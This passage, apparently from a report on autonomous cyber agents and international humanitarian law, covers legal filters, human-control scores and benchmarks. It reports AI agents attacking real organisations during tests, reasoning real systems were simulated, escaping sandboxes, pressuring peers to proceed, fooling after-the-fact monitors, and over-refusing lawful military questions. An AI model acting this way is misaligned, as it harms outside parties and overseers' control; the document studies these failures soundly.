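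A more serious gap is that none of the written filters separately checks whether the target is a military objective. They cover treaties, the commander's goals, proportionality, the minimising of harm and Article 57(3). Kwik and colleagues assign that check to an earlier step, when the system selects possible targets, and the learned part of the system draws up the options. They also describe no rule that puts hospitals off limits, although the treaty filter might be able to hold one. Without such a rule, an attack on a hospital would pass the proportionality filter if the military advantage were large enough, but the law does not allow military advantage to justify such an attack. Arkin's governor avoids this problem because it checks its prohibitions before it weighs anything.

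Kwik and colleagues wanted to show that the task is possible in principle. They did not build or test the system, and they accept that some parts may be very hard to make. They expected software to learn to tell military aircraft from civilian aircraft before it could tell human fighters from civilians. They would verify the learned part statistically, by measuring its accuracy on its intended task, and the written part by legal and formal analysis. Even a complete proof that the written part is correct would not show how often the system mistakes a clinic's server for an army's.

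According to the Asser Institute's *Can AI independently decide to commit wartime treachery?* (2025), Kwik and Adriaan Wiese have since warned that AI agents defending military networks could learn to imitate protected symbols such as the red cross to make attackers call off their attacks. A filter on targets would not catch this, because the agent would not be attacking anything. If attackers learned that some red crosses were false, they would also have less reason to trust the real ones.

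### Limits that people set before launch

Some lawyers have proposed a less ambitious approach for cyber operations, in which the commander makes the legal judgements before launch and the software only has to stay within operational constraints. These are technical limits, set in advance, on what an agent may do, for how long and with what effects.

A commander might confirm that a particular system is a military objective, judge that the expected civilian harm is not excessive, and allow the agent to act against that system alone. The legal scholars Coco and Dias suggest further limits for AI systems. The system would need a minimum level of accuracy before it acted, and it would shut down after a set time or if an important safety feature deteriorated. A fail-safe would let a human take over. Another scholar, Perez, thinks many limits proposed for physical autonomous weapons would also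 suit cyber agents, such as restrictions on their tasks and on how much they can learn after launch. The Stuxnet worm had limits of this kind, including a narrow target and an expiry date.

The legal basis for these limits is the duty to take feasible precautions, which requires effort suited to the risk but not a guaranteed result. An army that could easily have given its agent an expiry date but didn't would struggle to argue that it had taken all feasible precautions. Lawyers have also suggested checking such limits during a weapons review. One published method for these reviews has nine steps.

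Time limits matter because legal judgements go out of date. A commander may correctly approve a server as a target on Monday, and the hosting company may move a clinic's records onto it on Wednesday. Landmines, which the ICRC counts as simple autonomous weapons, have a similar problem because a mine keeps the same trigger for years, even if civilians move nearby. The ICRC notes that armed forces have used mines with far fewer restrictions than other autonomous weapons. The harm to civilians led states to adopt treaties that ban or restrict landmines.

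Advocates of operational constraints accept that such constraints could satisfy the law without live human control only in a very narrow set of cases. The target would have to be military, validated beforehand, easy for the agent to identify from technical data, and unconnected to civilian systems. Its surroundings would have to be stable and predictable, so that the commander could be certain in advance that no civilians would suffer. The agent would have to be predictable, reliable and explainable, and to stop if in doubt. Any civilian harm the commander expected could not be excessive.

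None of the harder cases under IHL meets these conditions. The shared server holds civilian data, and the substation that supplies an airbase also supplies a city. The requirement on the agent is just as demanding. An agent that relies on a large AI model may behave unpredictably even on an isolated military network, so a perfect target alone would not put it in the narrow set.

In all other cases, these lawyers want a person to keep some control during the operation, and how much depends on the agent and the task. A fixed program needs less supervision than an agent that learns as it goes. If the commander planned the attack and approved the target, a person still has to resolve doubts, reassess the likely harm to civilians and be able to stop the attack. An agent that strikes back automatically at an intruder needs human supervision throughout, because nobody has examined the system it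 is about to hit.

Human supervision works only if the supervisor has time to understand what is happening. An agent can take many steps while its supervisor reads the description of one. Supervisors may also trust the machine too much, or miss the important record among thousands. For this reason, advocates of human control count supervision as a precaution only when it reduces the risk to civilians, so approving every step unread would not qualify.

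### Whether the law requires human judgement

In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, argues that the test for an autonomous weapon should be whether it can select and attack targets lawfully, not how much control humans have over it. Jensen reads Article 57 of Additional Protocol I as requiring a particular analysis before an attack, but not requiring a human to perform it. Jensen thinks future systems may perform this analysis at least as well as people, and applies the argument to both cyber agents and physical weapons.

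The ICRC draws the opposite conclusion from the same article, reserving the legal judgement for humans. It points out that the duty to take precautions falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and that states and armed groups can act only through people.

The wording partly supports the ICRC's position. "Those who plan or decide" most naturally means people, and a person still decides to launch even the most independent agent. But the phrase doesn't specify how much of the analysis that person may leave to software. Commanders already rely on estimates of blast damage that they could not calculate themselves.

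Jensen also relies on the conduct of states. Governments discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have not agreed that the law requires human involvement in selecting and attacking targets. Some weapons already select and attack targets without it. Israel's Harpy NG, for example, can circle for hours over an area that people have chosen and attack enemy radars there. This is good evidence that states have not accepted a general ban, but weaker evidence about an agent on a shared network, because a server, unlike a radar, is not a military object by nature.

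The legal scholar Kurosaki, whom Jensen cites, calls the human-centred approach a product of history that the law could change. Britain took a different line in 2019, telling other governments that human control comes from many safeguards over a weapon's whole life, from design to use. On that view, and on Haataja's, the operational constraints in a cyber agent are a form of human control.

The campaign group Article 36, named after the Protocol's rule on weapons reviews, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" and wanted such control over every individual attack. Diplomats in these talks found that a single standard did not suit very different weapons well, and they now speak more often of human judgement and control appropriate to the context.

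For a target restriction, the dispute matters most when the agent is unsure. If it finds a database that might belong to a clinic, the ICRC's view would require it to stop or ask a person, while Jensen's would let it decide for itself, provided it could do so lawfully. Meeting that condition would be difficult because the agent would need information that may exist only at headquarters, such as whether the army has warned the clinic. Jensen also excludes systems capable of what the article calls cognition, and it is unclear whether that exclusion would cover an agent built on a 2026 language model.

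Jensen's test is in some ways stricter than one based on human control. A system that keeps selecting unlawful targets fails the test even if it has a human supervisor whose role the army has carefully documented. The test also makes an agent's legality depend largely on its error rate, which someone would have to measure under realistic conditions.

### A score for human control

In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) tried to measure meaningful human control with a score from 0 to 1, calculated as a weighted average of five ratings. The table gives the weights, the meaning of the lowest and highest ratings, and the ratings of a hypothetical well-governed system.

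| Rating | Weight | Lowest (0) | Highest (1) | Hypothetical system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | 0.25 | No record of how the system behaves | A record covering all intended conditions | 0.91 |
| Predict | 0.25 | The user can't tell how it selects targets | The user can list every possible target in advance | 0.85 |
| Override | 0.30 | No way to stop it | An operator can stop it at any time | 0.95 |
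| Time | 0.10 | Its actions are irreversible by the time anyone can see them | Hours or more in which to step in | 0.90 |
| Audit | 0.10 | No log of its actions survives | An outside body can review every action | 0.95 |

The hypothetical system's weighted ratings add up to 0.91. An agent allowed to attack only one approved server would score well on Predict. If the army told the same agent to find and disable the enemy's supply network, its Predict rating would fall sharply, because nobody could list its targets in advance.

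Nayak and colleagues then set a threshold that the score has to reach:

*MHC\** = (1 − *w*) × *π* + *w* × (1 − 1/*R*)

*MHC\** is the threshold for meaningful human control, and *w* is the weight of the Override rating, here 0.30. *π* is the probability that a target is civilian, using the highest value among the agent's possible targets. *R* is the smallest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm, which Nayak and colleagues set at 15.

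The formula gives the score of an imaginary system that only just satisfies two legal principles. To satisfy proportionality, the system needs an Override rating of 1 − 1/15, or about 0.93. To satisfy distinction, it needs each of the other four ratings to equal *π*, so the standard rises as the target becomes more likely to be civilian.

For a mixed target, they set *π* at 0.85. The threshold is then 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × (1 − 1/15) = 0.875, and the hypothetical system passes with a total score of 0.91. For a wholly civilian target, *π* is 1 and the threshold rises to 0.98, so the same system fails. Its total score meets the threshold only when *π* is 0.90 or lower.

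A system can get a high total despite a weak rating. One with perfect ratings elsewhere but only 0.60 for Override would score 0.88 and pass the mixed-target threshold, although its operator might be unable to stop it. Nayak and colleagues therefore also require each rating to be checked separately against the imaginary system. Their hypothetical system passes this check only up to a *π* of 0.85, because its Predict rating is 0.85, and so has no margin on the mixed target.

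The formula is only loosely tied to the law. Additional Protocol I forbids excessive civilian harm but gives no ratio, and Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that no court has adopted a ratio of 15. They also assume, without deriving it from the law, that a stricter ratio calls for a better off switch. The score measures how well people control an agent, and people in full control can still order an unlawful attack. A system with perfect ratings would score 1 and clear the 0.98 threshold for a hospital, but attacking the hospital would still be unlawful. Even at 0.85, an attacker who thinks a target is probably civilian would normally have to leave it alone. Nayak and colleagues do warn that passing doesn't prove compliance.

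The weights are illustrative, as Nayak and colleagues say, and nobody has fitted them to data. Changing them moves the mixed-target threshold only slightly. If the weight of Override varies between 0.15 and 0.45, the threshold stays between 0.86 and 0.89. The ratings matter more. Lowering all five by 0.05 would reduce the hypothetical system's score to 0.86 and make it fail.

Nayak and colleagues tested the ratings by giving three separate copies of a language model the scoring guide and short descriptions of each system, but not the original scores. The copies agreed closely and gave the hypothetical system between 0.80 and 0.82, below even the mixed-target threshold. Agreement between copies of one model is weak evidence that human experts would agree. Nayak and colleagues have designed an expert panel but not yet run it, and they conclude that it remains open whether any system an army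 could deploy would pass.

Their hypothetical system is also an easy case. It defends its owner's networks and is not allowed to disrupt or destroy anything outside them, so it would never touch the enemy's server. A high Predict rating would probably be harder to achieve for an agent that did, because it would be operating in a network its owner doesn't run.

Nayak and colleagues would still give the score legal force. Under their proposed treaty text, a state would be responsible for harm caused by its autonomous cyber weapon unless it could show both that the weapon's score exceeded the threshold and that the harm came from an action outside the weapon's programmed limits. For the hypothetical system and a mixed target, whether the first condition was met would depend on who did the scoring, since the state could cite 0.91 and its victims 0.80.

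## Laboratory tests of whether AI models refuse and stay within limits

Testers can count how often a model helps with an unlawful request, refuses a lawful one or acts against systems outside its assignment. These counts are less open to dispute than scores for human control. Researchers have published counts of all three errors for commercial AI models, but most of the tests had other purposes, so they provide only indirect evidence about protected targets.

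### Openly unlawful requests

The simplest test is to ask a model for help with a war crime. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, gave eight leading language models prompts that explicitly violated IHL. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which discusses the results, puts the number of prompts at 322, including requests for advice on targeting civilians or using prohibited weapons. Most of the models refused more than 90% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini and GPT-4o refused more than 98%, so each let through six at most. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best at explaining its refusals, doing so in 80% of cases. Without an explanation, a commander couldn't tell a legal objection from a malfunction.

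These results show that a model can connect an act with the rule against it when someone describes the act. In the shared-server case, nobody describes the act, because the patient records become visible only after the agent has broken in. A model that refused all 322 prompts could therefore still shut the server down. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) likewise argues that refusing explicit violations may be a poor guide to legal risk in practice, because real conflicts also contain grey zones, so it tests models on sequences of actions in a simulated conflict.

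*WARBENCH* (2026) scored models' decisions in 136 military scenarios for compliance with international humanitarian law. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 92.0%, and the small model Llama-3.2-3B scored 31.0%. Even the most advanced models sometimes misjudged proportionality when several tactical goals competed. The small model's low score matters because an agent that has to work without a connection to a data centre might have to rely on a small model.

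*WARBENCH* also found that how often a model refused was unrelated to how lawfully it acted when it took part. An army therefore can't use a refusal rate in place of a compliance score.

*ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 21 models on 519 prompts and found that they varied substantially in how well they followed military doctrine. The prompts are based on US sources, including law of war guidance and rules of engagement, so a model could do well on this test and still misapply Additional Protocol I's stricter rule on dams.

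### Lawful questions that models decline

Models also refuse questions that soldiers may properly ask. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions written by US Army veterans, one of whom had spent 20 years in special forces. The veterans aimed for questions that soldiers would realistically and commonly ask but that a model might treat as unsafe. The table shows results for six of the models, as percentages.

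| Model | Answered | Deflected | Refused | Blank or lacked information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 6.2 | 25.8 | 1.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 6.5 | 33.5 | 13.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4 | 3.0 | 54.6 | 0.0 |
| MiniMax M2 | 8.7 | 21.3 | 69.7 | 0.3 |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 95.2 | 0.0 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8 | 0.0 | 98.2 | 0.0 |

A deflection is a vague reply or a change of subject. FitzGerald and colleagues attribute the blank replies to filters outside the model. They expect that a military customer could have these filters removed fairly easily.

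The veterans picked questions that models were likely to refuse, so the figures don't show how often models decline military work in general. In *WARBENCH*, Claude Opus 4.6 refused only 8.1% of the time. Wording also affects refusal rates, which fell to 80.5% for GPT 5.2 and 8.9% for DeepSeek R1 when other AI models wrote 1,500 variations on the veterans' questions.

FitzGerald and colleagues at EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models, argue that such models should never refuse. But a model that never refused would also help attack a hospital, so only people or other software could protect the hospital.

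Telling a model that a request is official may make it refuse harmless requests more often. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) added claims of official authority to harmless questions and found that four small models refused more of them. The effect was much weaker in German than in French. According to the paper, similar problems are likely in military use, where an operator might reasonably tell a model that the mission is lawful to reassure it.

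Developers may be able to reduce false refusals without weakening a model's safeguards. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests in early testing than the previous version. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, its filters have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and an army could hope for a similar improvement in an agent's ability to tell clinics from barracks. However, not all the blocked requests were false refusals, and the 60% figure doesn't show how many were.

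Further training on military material does not necessarily change how often a model refuses. EdgeRunner's own 20B model, a military version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, refused 96.7% of the veterans' questions, compared with 97.0% for the original. But anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) can remove its trained refusals. A published refusal rate therefore applies only to the tested copy, and an army's copy may behave differently.

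### Agents that reached real organisations

A model's statements about an act don't reliably predict what it will do as an agent. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 took part in price-fixing in a business simulation, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical. Several accidents during cyber tests in 2026 provide more evidence, because the agents acted against real organisations.

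The accidents at Anthropic happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, in six of which Claude models gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs. The models had their usual safety training, but the company had switched off the separate filters against misuse. An army's cyber agent might well be set up similarly.

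The instructions in these exercises wrongly said that the agent had no internet access, and they did not define the scope, meaning the systems the agent was allowed to attack. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept the models off the internet.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name. Each time, it recognised that the company's systems were real but carried on. Anthropic replayed one of these runs and paused it to ask whether the model had permission. The model said yes in 75% of samples. When Anthropic asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's live systems, the model answered every time that it had no permission. When nobody asked, its reasoning raised the question of ownership or permission in only 1.5% of replays.

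Opus 4.7 could therefore answer the question correctly but hardly ever considered it unprompted. An agent on the shared server would have to check, without being told to, whose records it was about to destroy. Most refusal tests put the question to the model, so they don't measure whether the model would consider it on its own.

Early in its run, Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then concluded that the internet it had reached was simulated. Its actions affected 15 real systems and gave it access to a security company's database. When Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model the same evidence without the preceding history, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The model's judgement seems to have been worse when the correct conclusion would have stopped its work. An agent ordered to disable a supply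 network might similarly decide that a folder of patient records was a decoy.

A third model, an internal research model, stopped after it identified its target as real. Anthropic first reported this as an encouraging sign, but in replays from the same point the model stopped only about 5.5% of the time. Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model, stopped about 14% of the time. A single run in which an agent spares a hospital would likewise be weak evidence that it would do so reliably.

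The British case was different because the testers had deliberately left internet access on. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. The 19 unsanctioned actions occurred in ten of these runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that they occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm, partly because a person reviewing the most serious attempt rejected it.

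AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it saw no need to with models trained to behave well. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. That explains only part of the behaviour, since some agents strayed even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

Hard tasks played a similar role at OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its agents left their test environment and compromised parts of the company's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198. Some agents noted that Hugging Face might be out of bounds and kept going. When another hesitated over doing unauthorised harm,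 a fellow agent told it to proceed and set a six-minute deadline. A test of a single agent would not have revealed this kind of pressure from other agents.

### Whether agents respect a stated limit

Anthropic's replays of the Opus 4.7 incident come closest to testing how an agent treats a target that is off limits. The researchers returned the model to moments in the original run, changed one piece of information and recorded what it did next. The table shows the percentage of replays in which it acted against the real company.

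| Change to the original run | Only read pages or data | Altered data, scanned or tried to bypass access controls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9 | 20.8 | 69 |
| Added a record showing that the company was real and years old | 50.0 | 16.7 | 67 |
| Added a notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 20.8 | 2.1 | 23 |
| Added an operator's note prohibiting access | 0 | 0 | 0 |

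Proof that the company was real made almost no difference, but a notice on the system cut the more harmful actions to about a tenth of their original rate. If the result carried over to hospitals, an agent might recognise a hospital and still attack it unless it also understood that hospitals were forbidden.

The zero in the last row is not conclusive. The percentages fit a sample of about 48 replays per condition. If that is the sample size, a true failure rate of up to about 6% could still produce no failures. The operator's note also depended on someone already knowing that the agent had reached the wrong company. A commander who knew that much about the shared server could tell the agent to leave the records alone. The difficult cases are those in which nobody at headquarters knows the records are on the server.

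A general limit set at the start appears to work less well. Anthropic built a simulated exercise with a stated scope and put the only solution outside that scope. This resembles a mission in which the only way to disable the supply schedules is through the hospital's system. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving a person, in 82% of 150 runs. The rate was 33% for Mythos 5.1, 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 4.7, which had obeyed the operator's note every time, took such an action in 22% of runs.

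The two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. In the second, an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. Also, whenever a model did serious harm, it had concluded that at least some of what it saw was fake. The whole exercise was indeed a simulation, so the results may not show how the model would behave in a real network.

Models have improved more clearly at staying within limits during ordinary work. Developers often run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files, tools and networks they can reach. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and found that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

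*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that gives agents routine tasks and leaves something helpful just outside the sandbox. Recent Claude models still reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but they misbehave there far less often than earlier models did. The difference between reaching outside and misusing what is there probably explains why the 3.1% figure is so much lower.

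A restriction for protected targets would need to draw a similar line. An agent may have to look at a server to learn that it belongs to a hospital, so a ban on looking could prevent it from recognising the hospital. But looking could also slow the hospital's work, which the duty to respect medical units forbids.

O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures, such as explaining the sandbox's rules to the model and giving it a tool to report weaknesses, reduced how often the model reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. A 96% reduction would lower a rate of one in three to about one in 75. However, these tasks were routine and did not involve breaking into systems, whereas an army's agent would have orders to break into some systems and stay out of others.

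### How well separate checks performed

Anthropic also ran several of its existing checks, which work outside the model, on the records of the first three incidents. One check, auto mode, examines each action before the agent carries it out. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suspects auto mode missed so many of the research model's actions because that run looked like a normal exercise, which auto mode had been instructed to allow. An army would have to give its own checker similar instructions, because the agent's job is to attack networks.

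Anthropic's misuse filters would have stopped all three incidents almost immediately, probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise. Filters that work this way would block every mission an army gave its agent, lawful or not.

A third check, which reviews records afterward, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning had led the checker to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and gave the checker only the instructions, actions and results, the checker flagged about 50%. A checker meant to protect hospitals might also work better if it were given the files the agent had found without the agent's explanation of why they didn't matter.

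### What nobody has measured

None of these tests, nor any other known published test, put an agent in a network that contained both lawful and protected targets. There is therefore no public figure for how often an agent fails to recognise protected targets, or for how many lawful ones it would wrongly leave alone at the same setting. The replays of the Opus 4.7 incident measured restraint towards one company that was always off limits, so they could not detect false refusals.

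The tests also leave out the partial solutions that the law often requires. A tester could give an agent a server that holds both supply schedules and patient records and see whether it deletes only the schedules. Another test could change a target's status halfway through, for example by moving a clinic's data onto a machine that the commander had already approved as a target. A third could order the agent to shut down a pump station without mentioning that the station supplies a city's drinking water.

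AISI and others already build simulated networks, so such tests would need little new technology. A first test could avoid most legal disputes by using clear cases, such as a server that holds only patient records.

To show with 95% confidence that an agent misses fewer than 1% of protected systems, testers would have to present it with about 300 of them and see no misses. Those systems would also have to resemble the ones the agent would encounter in use, including in their language. If a short claim of authority can affect a model differently in French and German, a good result on English-language hospital records is weak evidence of how the agent would treat records in Arabic or Korean.

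## How reliably a networked system can be identified as protected

A pilot can identify a hospital by its location on a map, its shape and perhaps a red cross on the roof. An agent in a network often starts with only a machine's address, a number that other machines use to send it data. The agent can't tell from this number what the machine does.

Internet researchers face the same difficulty and have measured how well software handles it. Their categories come from business statistics rather than IHL, but their results are the closest public evidence on how often a classifier would miss a hospital or waterworks.

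### What an address reveals

Public registers show which organisation runs the network that an IP address belongs to. There are about 120,000 such networks, which engineers call autonomous systems (the term is unrelated to autonomous weapons). A large hospital may run its own. A small clinic usually rents its connection from an internet provider and its servers from a hosting company, so the register lists those companies instead of the clinic.

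A few companies own the addresses of many websites. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) matched about 1.38 million website address records to the companies that own the addresses. Cloudflare held 40.0% of them, Amazon 16.9%, and the top three companies together 59.2%. A hospital, a newspaper and an army's recruitment page could all use addresses owned by the same company. The sample covers only websites, so the shares may differ for the internal systems of hospitals and armies.

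Industrial equipment is just as hard to trace. *Online Discoverability and Vulnerabilities of ICS/SCADA Devices in the Netherlands* (2020) could not sort Dutch industrial controllers by organisation and sector because their IP addresses led only to internet providers. Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis (2025), in *All that Glitters is not Gold*, found the same pattern worldwide. Of the 119,534 apparently real industrial devices in their April 2024 data, 98.3% had an IP address belonging to an internet provider.

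The way a device communicates often reveals little about what it does either. One general-purpose standard from 1979 accounted for 38.3% of those devices, and a controller that uses it might open the gates of a dam or run a bottling line. Another 388 devices shared an address with an email server. Mladenov and colleagues looked into some of them and found the email and web servers of industrial plants. One address can therefore lead to several machines with different functions.

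A device's address can also change. Of the real devices seen in January 2024, 68% were at the same address in April. Mladenov and colleagues think most of the others were still running but had new addresses, because many internet providers reassign addresses automatically. At that rate, a no-strike list of 1,000 addresses would have about 320 stale entries within four months. A stale entry may protect an unrelated device, while the clinic it was meant for has a new address that isn't on the list. A hospital with its own network would probably keep its addresses for longer.

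### How well software can classify network owners

Ziv, Izhikevich and colleagues (2021) built ASdb, a system that uses business databases, website classifiers and machine learning to sort the owners of networks into 17 industries and 95 narrower categories. To check it, computer-networking researchers classified 150 randomly chosen networks by hand, with two of them labelling each one independently and then settling their differences. ASdb chose the right industry for 93% of the networks it could classify and the right narrower category for 75%. When its data sources contradicted one another, it chose the right industry only 60% of the time. Ownership details also changed at least once in about four months for 4% of networks.

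*Linnaeus* (Piotto, Beiró and colleagues, 2026) reports serious errors in ASdb, which labelled the chip company NVIDIA a museum and Cloudflare a government body. The paper's system, also called Linnaeus, uses a language model to read each organisation's name, country and website, and a second model to analyse technical facts about its network. The researchers labelled 1,870 networks by hand and tested the system on networks kept out of the language model's training.

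Two of their measures, recall and precision, correspond to the two errors a target restriction can make. If the category is hospitals, recall is the share of hospitals that the system labels as hospitals, so low recall means missed protected targets. Precision is the share of hospital labels that are correct, so low precision means false refusals. Piotto and colleagues also retrained Linnaeus on other ways of dividing up industries, and the table shows the results.

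| Categories and labels used | Health: precision | Health: recall | Utilities: precision | Utilities: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linnaeus's own categories | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| ASdb's categories, relabelled by hand | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| United Nations categories | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| ASdb's categories, original labels | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The results depend heavily on how a category is defined. Recall is 0.94 for Linnaeus's own health category, which consists of hospitals and health insurers, but 0.72 for the UN's, which adds social work. IHL's medical units include military field hospitals but not insurers. None of these schemes gives a separate figure for water, which Linnaeus puts in one category with electricity, gas and oil.

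A single accuracy figure can be misleading. Linnaeus is 98% accurate on energy and utilities by the usual measure, which also counts correct exclusions, such as deciding that a bank is not a utility, but it misses about a third of the utilities. Utilities make up only about 3% of the sample, so a classifier that never used the label would be about 97% accurate. Software advertised as 98% accurate may therefore miss many waterworks.

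The results for hospitals look excellent but rest on very few cases. The sample contains 27 hospitals, and the published figures are consistent with a test set containing eight of them, in which Linnaeus found all eight and wrongly labelled one other organisation as a hospital. That result is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 31%.

The sample may also be too easy to classify. To find enough examples of rare categories, Piotto and colleagues searched for typical keywords in English, Russian and five other European languages. A model that reads names is likely to recognise a hospital found by such a search. The searches did not cover Arabic, Persian, Chinese or Korean.

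When applied to 118,695 networks, Linnaeus left 26,469 of them (22%) without a label. An agent would need a rule for unlabeled networks. Additional Protocol I presumes civilian status in case of doubt, which suggests that the agent should leave them alone.

A stronger language model would probably improve these results. Linnaeus relies on GPT-4o-mini, a small model by 2026 standards, and training it and labelling every network cost about $30, so an army could easily afford something better. But no model can identify which of a hosting company's customers are clinics from the company's name. Linnaeus also recognised only 41% of hosting companies, so it would often fail to warn an agent that many unrelated customers might share a network.

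### Medical images, water controls and decoys

Some systems reveal their function more clearly. Hospitals exchange X-rays and other scans through a standard called DICOM, so a server that uses it probably handles medical images, unless it is a honeypot, a decoy that security researchers run to attract and study intruders. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (Yaben, Elzer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed imaging services reachable from the internet. Removing decoys and other false readings cut the apparent number by 39%, and the study classified the remaining 3,979 as real.

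Decoys are common among apparent industrial systems too. Mladenov and colleagues estimate that decoys made up about 15% of these systems in April 2024 and 25% in January 2025. For one standard used by electricity and water companies, the share was nearly half.

An attack on a decoy harms no patients, but decoys give an agent a reason to dismiss real hospitals as fake. Claude Mythos 5 made a similar mistake in Anthropic's exercises when it decided that the real internet was a simulation. An agent that treated every apparent imaging service as fake would be wrong about six times in ten, based on figures from Yaben and colleagues.

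Both groups had trouble checking their labels. Yaben and colleagues never opened medical records, to protect patients, so they could not tell whether a server belonged to a hospital, a research institute or a vet. An agent could find out by opening the files, but this might disturb a hospital's work. Mladenov and colleagues asked some owners directly, which an attacker could hardly do with an enemy's systems. A large energy company in Northern Europe confirmed that one device was real, and a Dutch research network confirmed that four suspected decoys belonged to security researchers. Four industrial plants in Germany had not replied after 90 days.

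An operator's control screen can help identify a protected system. In October 2024, researchers at the security company Censys identified nearly 400 control screens for US water facilities and confirmed them by viewing images of the screens, according to Censys' *Turning Off the (Information) Flow*. An agent that can interpret such a screen might recognise a waterworks that it couldn't identify from the network address. But the count doesn't show how many facilities the researchers missed, so recall can't be calculated from it. By May 2025, fewer than 6% of the screens were still open to view, because the owners had secured them after a warning. The waterworks were presumably still operating, but outsiders could no longer identify them in the same way.

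Asking owners to register their systems would not solve the problem on its own, because owners cannot list or mark devices they don't know about. Cole Dutton, an analyst at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), said that many water utilities the agency contacted did not know they had devices on the internet, according to MeriTalk. The agency found weaknesses at 277 water-sector sites in 2025 (EPA, 2026).

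### When protected systems are rare

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms if the things it looks for are rare. In a hypothetical example, an agent has access to 100,000 systems, of which 1,000 are protected and 99,000 are lawful targets. Its classifier recognises 95% of the protected systems and wrongly flags 2% of the lawful targets.

The classifier correctly flags 950 protected systems and misses 50. It also wrongly flags 1,980 lawful targets, so only about 32% of its 2,930 flags are correct.

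For civilians, the 50 misses matter most. They might be 50 clinics, or 50 machines in one hospital. Nothing distinguishes them from the other 97,020 systems that the classifier leaves unflagged, so an officer checking unflagged systems at random would on average have to examine about 1,900 to find one.

The commander mainly sees the flags, and about two out of three are wrong. At ten minutes each, reviewing them all would take nearly 490 hours. If the staff lost patience and overrode half the flags without looking, they would expose another 475 protected systems, bringing the total to 525, more than ten times the 50 that the classifier missed. A high rate of false alarms can therefore endanger civilians, even though each false alarm on its own spares a target.

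The share of correct flags depends on how common protected systems are in the network, as well as on the classifier. If 10,000 of the 100,000 systems were protected, about 84% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. Piotto and colleagues added examples of rare categories to their sample, so Linnaeus's precision on those categories would probably be lower across the whole internet.

In most civilian networks the proportions are reversed, and nearly every system is protected. Suppose 99,000 systems are civilian and 1,000 are military, and the classifier looks for military ones with the same error rates. It would label 2,930 systems as military, and 1,980 of them would be civilian. These false alarms are the dangerous errors. If an army used the results as its list of approved targets, about two thirds of the entries would be unlawful, so people would have to confirm each one.

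### No-strike lists and the school in Minab

On land, a no-strike list has the advantage that buildings don't move and analysts can check them in satellite images. Even so, the records used for physical targeting can be years out of date.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a US strike hit a school in the southern town of Minab. At least 123 children died, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised by Erfan (2026) in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The headline mentions only AI, but the findings in the article also include flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts.

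凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese report on the US press coverage, cites US officials as saying that the military had identified the site as a military facility years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. US analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

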